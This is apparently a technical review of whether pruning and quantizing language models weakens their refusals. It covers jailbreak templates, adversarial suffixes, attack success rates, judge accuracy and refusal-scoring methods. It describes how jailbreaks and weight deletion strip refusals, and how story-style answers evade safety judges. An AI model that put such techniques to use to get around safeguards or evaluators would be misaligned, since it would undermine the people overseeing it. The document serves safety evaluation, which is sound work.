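Most work on expert pruning doesn't measure whether removing experts damages refusals, even where the table headings suggest that it does. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports results under "Safety, Bias & Ethics", but the tests there are Winogender (gender bias in reading pronouns), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Moral Stories (judging conduct). One version of gpt-oss-20b with randomly chosen experts removed scored 55.5 on Moral Stories, against 52.9 for the original, so the test is a poor way to detect damage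 from pruning. *RAZOR* (2026) warns in its ethics statement, without measuring this, that removing experts can alter safety-related responses even when aggregate performance holds up, and recommends a separate safety evaluation.

The closest detailed measurement is of a related method for reducing computation. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept every expert but ran only about two thirds of the usual number for each token, skipping those the router weighted least. They sent each model 472 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside a jailbreak template that forbids apologies and disclaimers. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

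| Model | Attack success rate, plain requests | Change with fewer experts | Attack success rate, with template | Change with fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% | 0.0 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 3.4% | −0.6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% | +3.4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7% | +0.8 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | −0.6 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% | 0.0 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
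| Moonlight-16B | 37.3% | −4.9 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points in any model with accuracy results, so an accuracy check would have passed them all. The rises with the template in the first three models are statistically significant. Two people labelled responses without knowing which setting produced them. Their labels show a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, counting only clearly harmful answers. In that model, 101 responses turned harmful, and 92 of them already differed from the original at the first token.

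This result doesn't apply directly to deleted experts. Much of the effect seems to come from the layer's total output shrinking when fewer experts contribute. Every model that leaves the remaining experts' weights unchanged became more compliant at some level of reduction. Among the four models that rescale those weights to a fixed sum, only Qwen3 became more compliant, and only when it ran two experts out of eight and its accuracy had collapsed. A model with deleted experts usually still runs the full number per token, so its output shrinks less, but it loses the deleted experts permanently. Potraghloo and colleagues cite *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression with Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Szentmiklossy and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that permanent compression also degrades safety.

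### Images on which pruned networks disagree

The idea that a steady average can hide concentrated damage predates chat models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify photographs. Their largest dataset was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. For each level of sparsity, they trained 30 networks from scratch, deleting the smallest weights during training. They trained another 30 without pruning.

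*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* finds the images that pruning affects by comparing the most common label among 30 unpruned networks with the most common label among 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differ, the image counts as a "pruning identified exemplar". Using 30 networks on each side makes it less likely that one unlucky training run will produce a disagreement. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

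| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The third column counts the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall average. At 50% sparsity, the network lost less than one point of accuracy, but 170 classes met this criterion. Some gained relative to the average, though the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. At 90% sparsity, the network gave about one test image in ten a new label.

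Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network and lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, yet the last column shows 2,019 disagreements for it, more than for 30% pruning. Many of the disagreements at mild sparsity are therefore probably images on which the networks were almost evenly split, so a new set of 30 networks could easily have changed the winning label. The growth to 5,136 is better evidence of damage from pruning.

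Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones the networks disagreed on. They judged the official label wrong or impossible to determine for 20% of the disagreement images, against 9% of the others. The disagreement images more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) and far more often required a fine distinction, such as one kind of crab from another (44% against 9%). Blur and similar defects made no difference. The unpruned network was also less accurate on the disagreement images, at 40% against 77% on the whole test set.

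The researchers conclude that compression hurts the "long-tail of less frequent instances", but their human study supports a slightly different reading. Photographs of several objects aren't rare, since 40% of the other images also show several objects. The disagreement images differ from the others most clearly in being ambiguous or difficult, and the unpruned network was already unsure of many of them.

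### The order in which language models lose abilities

Wang and Bagci tested whether the type of damage determines what a language model loses first. They damaged eight chat models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ. At each level of damage, they scored the models on 16 tasks of 300 questions each. They registered their main predictions before testing them.

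Tasks need a common scale, because guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam and roughly zero on naming a capital city. If a(d) is the accuracy at damage level d and κ is the score from guessing, the share of real ability left is

c(d) = (a(d) − κ)/(a(0) − κ)

A fall from 60% to 45% on a four-option exam leaves (45 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 57%. Wang and Bagci found that one simple formula fits most of these losses:

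c(d) ≈ e<sup>−n·h(d)</sup>

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task in a model, and n is the task's fragility. When h(d) is 0.7, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 70% of its ability and one with n = 2 keeps 25%.

Different types of damage produced nearly the same ranking of tasks by fragility, which suggests that the type of damage does not decide what fails first. Between two kinds of random damage to the same model, the median correlation was 0.90. Between the three compression methods and the random damage, it was 0.875, and it was still 0.73 after the researchers left out the four most extreme tasks. For Wanda and SparseGPT, the ranking in one model also closely matched the ranking in others, with median correlations of 0.92 and 0.93.

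Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights based on their effect on web text, so this calibration could have favoured tasks that resemble it. But both methods removed abilities in much the same order as damage applied without calibration data, which is evidence against that concern.

Wang and Bagci found that tasks failed earlier when the undamaged model had a smaller margin on them, measured as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. This held in every model, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Accuracy before damage was a weaker predictor than margin in six of the seven models.

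In their explanation, damage of size σ shifts a margin m by a random amount σξ, and the answer stays right as long as m + σξ > 0. Survival therefore depends only on the ratio m/σ. The formula above also requires the loss to be the product of a factor n that depends only on the task and a factor h that depends only on the damage. Only a power of m/σ meets both conditions, so n must be proportional to m<sup>−β</sup>. In an exploratory analysis, β was close to 2, so doubling the margin divides the fragility n by about four. Damage that halves one ability would then leave about 84% of another with twice the margin.

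Rare answers also failed early. For questions that the undamaged model got right, Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The more often a capital city appeared alongside its country, the longer the model kept it (median correlation 0.42), and the pattern was similar for answers to science questions (0.38). Frequency barely mattered (0.08) in a control task where the model only had to look up codes in the prompt. How often the country appears in text also made little difference once they held the capital's frequency constant.

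The answer format also mattered. Under compression, writing an answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it in JSON, a strict data format, was 2.1 times as fragile. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU therefore tests knowledge in the least fragile of these formats.

Some of the registered predictions failed, and the failures limit what one can infer:

- GPTQ followed the usual order within a model, but its order in one model said almost nothing about its order in another (median correlation 0.095, from six pairs).
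- Long answers didn't keep their places. Wang and Bagci tested step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and function calls in four models, comparing noise with Wanda. Only 10 of 16 combinations stayed near their position, short of the 75% they had required, and step-by-step mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three models.
- The rise in perplexity on a fixed text did not predict how much ability a model had lost. Fitted on seven models and tested on the eighth, it gave an R² of −0.88, which is worse than guessing the average loss every time. KL divergence on the same text did little better, at −0.15.

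The last failure concerns an ordinary ability, short-answer accuracy. If perplexity, the usual acceptance check, can't show how much of that accuracy a new model has lost, it is unlikely to do better for refusals.

None of the 16 tasks tests refusal. They cover arithmetic, capitals, looking up a code, copying a word, and ten sets of questions on knowledge and common sense. The four longer tasks don't involve harmful requests either, and Wang and Bagci state that they did not evaluate safety-critical use. Applying their results to refusals is therefore an inference.

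### Rarely used and weakly held

A behaviour can be rare without being fragile. If a model gives the first token of a refusal 95% probability and "Sure" 3%, the margin between them is ln(0.95/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. The same model might give two reasonable openings for an ordinary email 50% and 30%, a margin of 0.5 nats. It may write a thousand emails for every harmful request it refuses, but if margins determine when refusals change, as they do for short answers, pruning will change the choice of email opening long before it changes the refusal.

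The finding about rare answers doesn't clearly show that refusals are vulnerable to pruning either. The damage depended on how common the answer was, not the question, and "I can't help with that" is a stock answer even though harmful requests are unusual. Damaged models also tended to drift towards familiar answers, but a standard refusal and "Sure" are both familiar answers in a chat model, so it is hard to say which would become more frequent.

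Other evidence supports the importance of margins. Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested 50 quantized models for social bias in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. The results of Potraghloo and colleagues also fit. Using fewer experts did not make Qwen1.5-MoE answer plain harmful requests more often, but it raised compliance by 18 points when the template had already brought the model close to an even split between refusing and complying. If this pattern holds for pruning, hesitant refusals, such as those for borderline or disguised requests, are the first to worry about, and a model could lose many of them while still declining every blatant request.

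There are two reasons not to rely on margins alone. First, the HumanEval result suggests that calibration text can matter a great deal when whole experts are removed, even though it hardly changed the order when Wanda and SparseGPT deleted single weights. Second, refusals may depend on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, removed refusals by deleting about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for the purpose, while accuracy largely held. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those weights, though, and might leave most of them in place. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to remove this weakness by deleting the neurons that refusals depend on during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse through other parts of the network.

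## Building and scoring a test of refusals

To test refusals directly, the tester sends the same harmful requests to the dense and pruned models and scores both sets of answers by the same rule. Small choices in this procedure can change a refusal rate by tens of percentage points, so the tester should settle them before running either model.

### Choosing the requests

The harmful requests should cover several types of harm, because a pruned model might still refuse to explain how to build a weapon but start writing fraudulent messages. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of requests that spans 11 prohibited uses. Each request also needs a severity label, because the overall refusal rate would stay the same if a model started refusing five requests for insults and answering five requests for nerve agents. Labelling the requests in advance stops the tester from deciding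 afterwards that the lost refusals were minor.

Some of the requests should be borderline, because compression may remove hesitant refusals first. The list should also exclude any text used for calibration or healing, since a model may refuse a request it was trained on but answer a similar one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) checked the test prompts in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* against their safety training data and dropped those that overlapped.

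To measure over-refusal, the test also needs harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, 25 in each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about violence in a video game, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made 200 unsafe counterparts through small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. A model that refuses both versions is probably responding to the word "kill", and one that answers both isn't separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

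However, Röttger and colleagues say that XSTest's unsafe questions mainly serve to check the results on the safe ones and aren't a comprehensive evaluation of safety. A release test therefore needs harmful requests from other sources too.

### Jailbreaks, languages, conversations and tools

Known jailbreak prompts, other languages, long conversations and tool use each need a separate group of test items, or stratum, with its own refusal rate. With fewer experts, Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance rate rose by 18 percentage points, but only for requests inside the jailbreak template. In a test with nine plain requests for every one in the template, the combined compliance rate would have risen by less than two points.

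For the jailbreak stratum, the tester can use the same harmful requests in plain form and inside several templates, so that any difference comes from the template. One template is not enough because the most effective one can differ between models. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and compared 91 attack templates on them. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of their later training examples, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A pruned model comes from the same pretraining run as its dense parent, so the 67% figure is the closer comparison, but the study did not test pruning.

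Translating the requests lets researchers compare refusal rates across languages. Speakers of each language should check some of the scores, because a model that scores English answers well may do worse in other languages. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a study of multilingual fact-checking in which model judges had limited accuracy, especially outside widely used languages. That result may not hold for recognising refusals, which is a different task.

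In a conversation, the original and pruned models' early answers will differ, so the models soon stop responding to the same text. The tester can isolate the effect of pruning by giving both models the same transcript and scoring only the next answer. A thorough test would also let each model hold its own conversation, which is more realistic but makes the cause of a difference harder to identify.

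When a model can use tools, its actions matter more than its text. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the record of the program's actions contains the harmful effect, so merely reading malicious text doesn't count. Its automatic judges still made some mistakes, and every mistake that human checks found was a failed attack recorded as a success.

Tool tests can also make an incompetent model look safe. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been compressed by training them to write shorter chains of reasoning, not by pruning. They excluded smaller models from their results on harmful tool tasks because these models often scored near zero through lack of ability. A pruned model that can no longer call a tool would also complete fewer harmful tasks. Adding harmless tasks of similar difficulty would reveal this,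 since the model would fail those too.

### System prompt, chat template and decoding

The system prompt, the instruction that a developer places before the conversation, can greatly change how often a model refuses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of the safe questions in XSTest with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Adding a protective system prompt to a Mistral model raised the rate from 0.8% to 9.6%. If the dense model runs with a system prompt and the pruned model without one, the difference between their refusal rates could have little to do with pruning. Both models should use the system prompt planned for deployment.

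The chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Developers train a chat model to refuse requests that are formatted with a particular template, so a tester who omits the template or uses the wrong one may see fewer refusals even if pruning did not reduce them. The tester should check that the pruned model's files still contain the original template.

Greedy decoding gives one answer per request, so the test takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Huang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both used it. Sampling takes more compute but can detect a weakened refusal. Suppose the dense model refuses a request in 95 of 100 samples and the pruned model in 60. Greedy decoding might well produce a refusal from both. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) therefore treats refusal as a probability for each prompt, and Chang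 and colleagues drew 20 responses to every prompt. A release test is best run with the decoding settings that users will get, and greedy decoding can be added with little extra compute.

The maximum answer length also has to be the same for both models and long enough to include what follows an apology. Huang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens.

### Scoring by phrases, by a model or by people

The simplest scorer searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI", all of which are in a list published in *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025). It is fast and always gives the same result, and anyone can inspect the rule. But a phrase is only a sign of refusal, and the scorer can be wrong in both directions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of answers that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything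 harmful, and of an answer that refuses and then supplies the harmful content.

A second language model can act as a judge by reading the request and the answer and assigning a label. This handles unusual wording better, but judges differ in what they label. Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, labels content as safe or unsafe, while the judge that Huang and colleagues used labels whether the answer complies with the request. If a model responds to a request for a scam message with a paragraph about the history of banking, the answer is safe and doesn't comply, but it isn't a refusal. Zeng and colleagues would still count it towards "refusal accuracy", which they define as the share of answers that Llama Guard labels safe.

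*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven judges label the same answers and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The seven judges reached only about 0.23. Judges that look for compliance differed systematically from those that compare the content with a list of hazards. Attack success rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare.

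People can recognise refusals that no phrase list anticipates. Röttger and colleagues had two people label every answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and the two agreed on 94 to 98% of answers, depending on the model. Answers to jailbreaks are harder to label. Two researchers in Chang's group labelled 1,200 of them as refusals or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people checked a deliberately difficult set of 240 answers and still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial after discussing their disagreements.

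Any sizeable test will need an automatic scorer, with people checking a sample. For a pruned model, the best default seems to be a judge model with an explicit label for refusal, plus a phrase matcher as a second check that takes little compute. People could start by reading the responses on which the two disagree.

### Incoherent answers

Heavy pruning can make a model produce repetitive or meaningless text, which the three scoring methods treat differently. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers altered a Llama model's internal signals so strongly that it became unstable. Phrase matching counted its nonsense as compliance, and Llama Guard often labelled it unsafe. A HarmBench classifier, whose instructions exclude irrelevant answers, correctly recorded the attacks as failures.

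Excluding nonsense from successful attacks creates another problem if the judge has only two labels, because nonsense then gets the same label as a refusal. Huang and colleagues instructed their judge to give 1 to an answer that helps with the request and 0 to anything else, so nonsense should get a 0.

Suppose a dense model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10. After pruning, it refuses 60, answers 10 and produces nonsense for 30.

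| Scoring rule | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers without a refusal phrase | 10% | 40% |
| Share of answers that help with the request | 10% | 10% |
| Share without a refusal, after excluding nonsense | 10% | 14% |
| People with a separate label for nonsense | 10% harmful | 10% harmful, 30% nonsense |

Attacks appear four times as successful in the first row, but no more successful in the second. The model lost 30 refusals, but the number of harmful answers did not rise. Both facts matter because healing might restore the model's ability to write without restoring its refusals.

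Human scorers would make similar errors if their form had no label for nonsense. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. A scorer following that rule might mark rambling text as compliance, while another might mark it as a refusal because it contains nothing harmful.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids this by giving its judge separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish mixed with harmful content. Chang and colleagues used a rule to exclude answers with repetition or copied prompts, and calculated their rates from the rest. Anyone who uses such a rule on a pruned model should also report how many answers it removed. In the example, it would remove 30% of the pruned model's answers and none of the dense model's.

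### Checking the scores by hand

Recent estimates of how well automatic judges agree with people range from excellent to little better than chance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and that all five errors were safe answers labelled as compliance. The judge in Zeng's study agreed with people on 463 of 513 answers, or 90%. In the difficult sample for *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear-cut answers, or 78%, and Llama Guard matched it on 102.

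Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (*A Coin Flip for Safety*, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack, and found that automated judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Accuracy also depended on the model under test. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right on as few as 45% of answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 58% of answers from a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them were wrong.

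Much of the gap between these results probably comes from the choice of answers. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only the answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the coin-flip result doesn't mean that half the scores in an ordinary refusal test are wrong. But a judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still be inaccurate on the difficult answers, which may be the ones that changed after pruning.

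When comparing two models, what matters most is whether the judge makes the same errors on both. Let H be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

M = tH + f(1 − H)

If the judge flags the same share of harmful answers (t) and the same share of harmless ones (f) for both models, the measured difference in their rates of harmful answers is (t − f) times the true difference. In Zeng's sample, the judge caught 175 of 195 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 30 of 318 harmless ones, so t is about 0.90, f is about 0.09 and the factor is about 0.80. A true rise of ten percentage points would be measured as about eight, which is accurate enough for most decisions.

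The errors are much more serious if pruning changes how the model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers as stories, and the human labels stayed the same. But the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 36%, and its false alarms on harmless ones fell from 22% to 14%. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful in both the dense and the pruned model, but the pruned model now writes in this narrative style. By the formula, the judge would label 35% of the dense model's answers harmful and 24% of the pruned model's. The pruned model would seem 11 points safer even though it gives harmful answers just as often.

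The manual check should sample answers from both models in every stratum, including those the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged answers can't reveal harmful ones that the judge missed. If difficult answers make up a larger share of the sample than of the full test, the tester has to weight the results to correct for this. Two people should label each answer without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge labelled it. In Chang's study, the two researchers worked separately and settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's.

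### A worked case: four small models with layers removed

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured six abilities, including refusal. They used 126 calibration examples to find the layers whose output most resembled their input, then deleted those layers. One sixth of the examples came from a set that mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so the calibration data included refusals.

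Dhoka and colleagues tested refusals with 100 unsafe and 100 benign XSTest questions, using greedy decoding and each model's own chat template. They counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. At first the matcher missed refusals by Llama-3.2, because the model writes "can’t" with a curly apostrophe and the matcher matched only a straight one. They fixed the bug and rescored every safety result. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the undercount in this one model family for a difference in safety.

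One researcher then labelled 240 answers from unpruned, pruned and healed models without seeing which model had written them or how the matcher had scored them. The matcher's labels agreed with the researcher's on 92% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.84. Of the answers the matcher marked as refusals, 94% were refusals, and it found 88% of the refusals in the sample. For every 100 real refusals, it would therefore mark about 94 answers as refusals, 88 of them correctly. That is accurate enough to detect the large changes in this study. However, the published agreement figure combines all the models, so it doesn't show whether the matcher was equally accurate before and after pruning.

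The four models refused between 66 and 97% of the unsafe questions before pruning, and between 29 and 51% afterwards. This is clear evidence of lost refusals, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers replaced them, because Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the other responses were harmful. Some may have been useless or incoherent.

The fall looks much smaller in the study's balanced safety score. If a model refuses a share u of the unsafe questions and a share b of the benign ones, the score is

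S = (u + 1 − b)/2

| Model | Layers removed | Balanced score before pruning | Share of score kept | Share kept after chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The fourth column is misleading because a model can get a balanced score of 0.5 without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses everything, u and b are both 1, so S is 0.5. If it refuses nothing, or produces only nonsense without refusal phrases, both are 0 and S is still 0.5. A completely broken model would therefore keep 59 to 68% of the original scores in the table, which makes keeping 75 to 85% much less impressive.

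Chance correction, which Wang and Bagci also used, subtracts this 0.5 from both scores before dividing. The pruned Qwen model scored about 0.584, which is 80% of the unpruned model's 0.73. After correction, the figure is (0.584 − 0.5)/(0.73 − 0.5), or 37%. Since S − 0.5 equals (u − b)/2, the corrected figure is the fraction of the gap between the two refusal rates that remains after pruning. For Qwen, the gap shrank from 46 points to about 17.

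Other abilities failed before refusal in these models. The models kept at most 5% of their original function-calling scores and at most 7% of their mathematics scores, so a test of either would have exposed the damage. An exam such as MMLU might have missed it. SmolLM2 kept 87% of its MMLU score, a loss of about six points, but only 29% of its corrected safety score.

Dhoka and colleagues then healed the models by training them on the dense models' own answers, drawn from six sets of data. One of these sets contained the harmful requests. They compared several ways of dividing a million training tokens among the sets, including an equal split, a split in proportion to the damage, and a planner that used short trial runs to predict which data would help most. On Qwen, the planner gave no tokens at all to the set with harmful requests. Even so, the balanced score returned almost to its original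 value:

Before pruning: (0.97 + 0.49)/2 = 0.73

After pruning and healing: (0.50 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72

The healed model kept 99% of the original score (0.72 against 0.73). But it refused only 50% of the unsafe questions, down from 97%, and 6% of the benign ones, down from 51%. The score barely changed because the drop in wrong refusals almost offset the drop in correct ones. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal this, because the gap between the two refusal rates only narrowed from 46 to 44 points, so the corrected score is still 96% of the original.

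| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe questions refused | Benign questions refused | Balanced score relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Healed, equal split | about 99% | 59% | 0.96 |
| Healed, split by damage | about 68% | 9% | 1.09 |
| Healed, planner | 50% | 6% | 0.99 |
| Healed, equal split, 4.48 million tokens | about 98% | 52% | 1.00 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the balanced scores and the benign refusal rates. The model healed in proportion to the damage has a higher balanced score than the dense model, although its refusal rate on unsafe questions is about 29 points lower. The equal split has the lowest score in the table, even though it restored nearly all the refusals of unsafe questions. It also restored the dense model's tendency to refuse harmless ones.

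Dhoka and colleagues conclude that the better balance depends on the deployment. Someone running a general assistant might welcome the fall in refusals of harmless questions, since the original Qwen model refused half of them in a test designed to provoke such mistakes. The bank that allowed a loss of two percentage points in refusals of fraudulent requests would have to reject the planner's version, whatever its balanced score, if those refusals fell by a similar 47 points.

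## What direct tests of compressed models have found

The four small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned lost many of their refusals, but they also lost nearly all their mathematical ability, so they would have failed an ability test. Lost refusals are harder to detect with a benchmark when a compressed model keeps its scores. Several studies have measured both ability and refusal after compression, with conflicting results on whether refusals fall at all.

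### Light pruning of the attention layers

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that a small amount of pruning made Llama 2 Chat refuse more often. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech, and put each task into ten jailbreak templates to make 2,250 prompts. They then pruned three 7-billion-parameter chat models with Wanda and tested them without healing.

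The main results come from pruning only the attention layers, which hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so 20% sparsity in those layers removes about 6% of the whole model. Refusals by Llama 2 Chat rose as sparsity went from zero to 20%, and the researchers reported an average improvement of 8.5% across the five categories. At 30% sparsity, refusals fell below the unpruned model's level. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral hardly changed.

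The benchmark scores do not show this reversal. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 6.94 in the dense model to 7.16 at 20% sparsity and 7.26 at 30%, while MMLU fell from 48.3 to 47.5 and then 47.0. Both pruned versions are well within the usual perplexity limit of 1.15 times the original. Someone choosing between them on these scores would find them nearly identical, even though one refuses more than the original and the other refuses less.

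Hasan and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 model to label each answer as refused, incomplete or correct, and counted the last two as successful attacks. Incoherent answers therefore count against the pruned model, so they can't explain the extra refusals at 20%, but they could explain part of the loss at 30%. The classifier agreed with human labels on all 59 validation examples, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as about 5%, which is large compared with an 8.5% improvement.

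Two further tests add little support. The researchers put requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, into their templates. The dense model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the pruned versions refused between 5,695 and 5,706, so there was almost no room to improve. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to a request. The attack succeeded on four of ten requests for the dense model, and on five, four, none and four at sparsities of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for such small counts, gives about 0.09, and this was one of four comparisons. Resistance to the templates had also already got worse at 30%.

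### Removing half the weights

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned much more heavily, removing half the weights from Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion). They gave each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

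The researchers ran Wanda with two kinds of calibration text. The general text was ordinary instructions with anything related to safety removed. The safety text was other AdvBench requests together with Llama 2's refusals. They then attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, strings like those the automated search produces. On Llama 2, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the dense model to 24% after pruning with general text, but only to 13% with safety text. On Llama 3, it rose from 1% to 13% with general text and to 4% with safety text.

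When requests carried no adversarial suffix, pruning with Wanda raised attack success on Llama 2 from 16% to 17% with either calibration text, so a tester who used only these plain requests would have concluded that Wanda had left refusals intact. The dense model complied more often with plain requests than with suffix requests, probably because Chhabra and Khalili used Llama's chat template only for the suffix requests. Magnitude pruning raised the rate on plain requests to 60%, although phrase matching would have counted any gibberish as a successful attack.

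Chhabra and Khalili don't report benchmark scores for the dense models, so their results can't show whether an ability test would have detected the loss. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports both benchmark scores and jailbreak success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The dense model scored 71.8 on MMLU, and jailbreaks succeeded 7.7% of the time. With SparseGPT at 20% sparsity, MMLU was 71.5 and jailbreak success was 9.0%. At 50% sparsity, MMLU fell to 66.3 and jailbreak success rose to 17.3%. A third version, which also had half its weights removed but in the regular two-in-four pattern (2:4), had an MMLU score of 55.9 and a jailbreak success rate of 25.0%.

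In this case, MMLU was a fair indicator of lost jailbreak resistance. The version that kept its MMLU score lost little resistance, and the two that lost a lot of resistance also dropped more than five points on MMLU. Magnitude pruning at 50% was an exception, because jailbreak success fell to 5.7%, below the dense model's rate. But the pruned model's score on school mathematics had dropped from 80.1 to zero, so it probably could no longer give a useful answer to anyone, including an attacker.

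### Seven pruning and quantization variants on two models

von Rad and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with two pruning methods, each in an unstructured and a 2:4 version, and three quantization methods. They also tested two Minitron models, for which NVIDIA had cut Llama 3.1 down to half its size and healed the result by training it to imitate the original. The table gives MMLU scores and the share of plain misuse requests that each model refused.

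| Version | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Llama 3.1: misuse refused | Qwen 2.5: MMLU | Qwen 2.5: misuse refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61.4 | 87.0% | 71.8 | 91.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.6 | 77.9% | 67.0 | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3 | 80.1% | 66.7 | 81.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 | 59.5% | 54.3 | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3 | 68.3% | 55.6 | 79.4% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2 | 87.1% | 70.8 | 89.4% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4 | 88.7% | 70.8 | 87.9% |
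| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.8 | 87.3% | 71.1 | 89.6% |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.9 | 36.0% | – | – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 58.0 | 35.6% | – | – |

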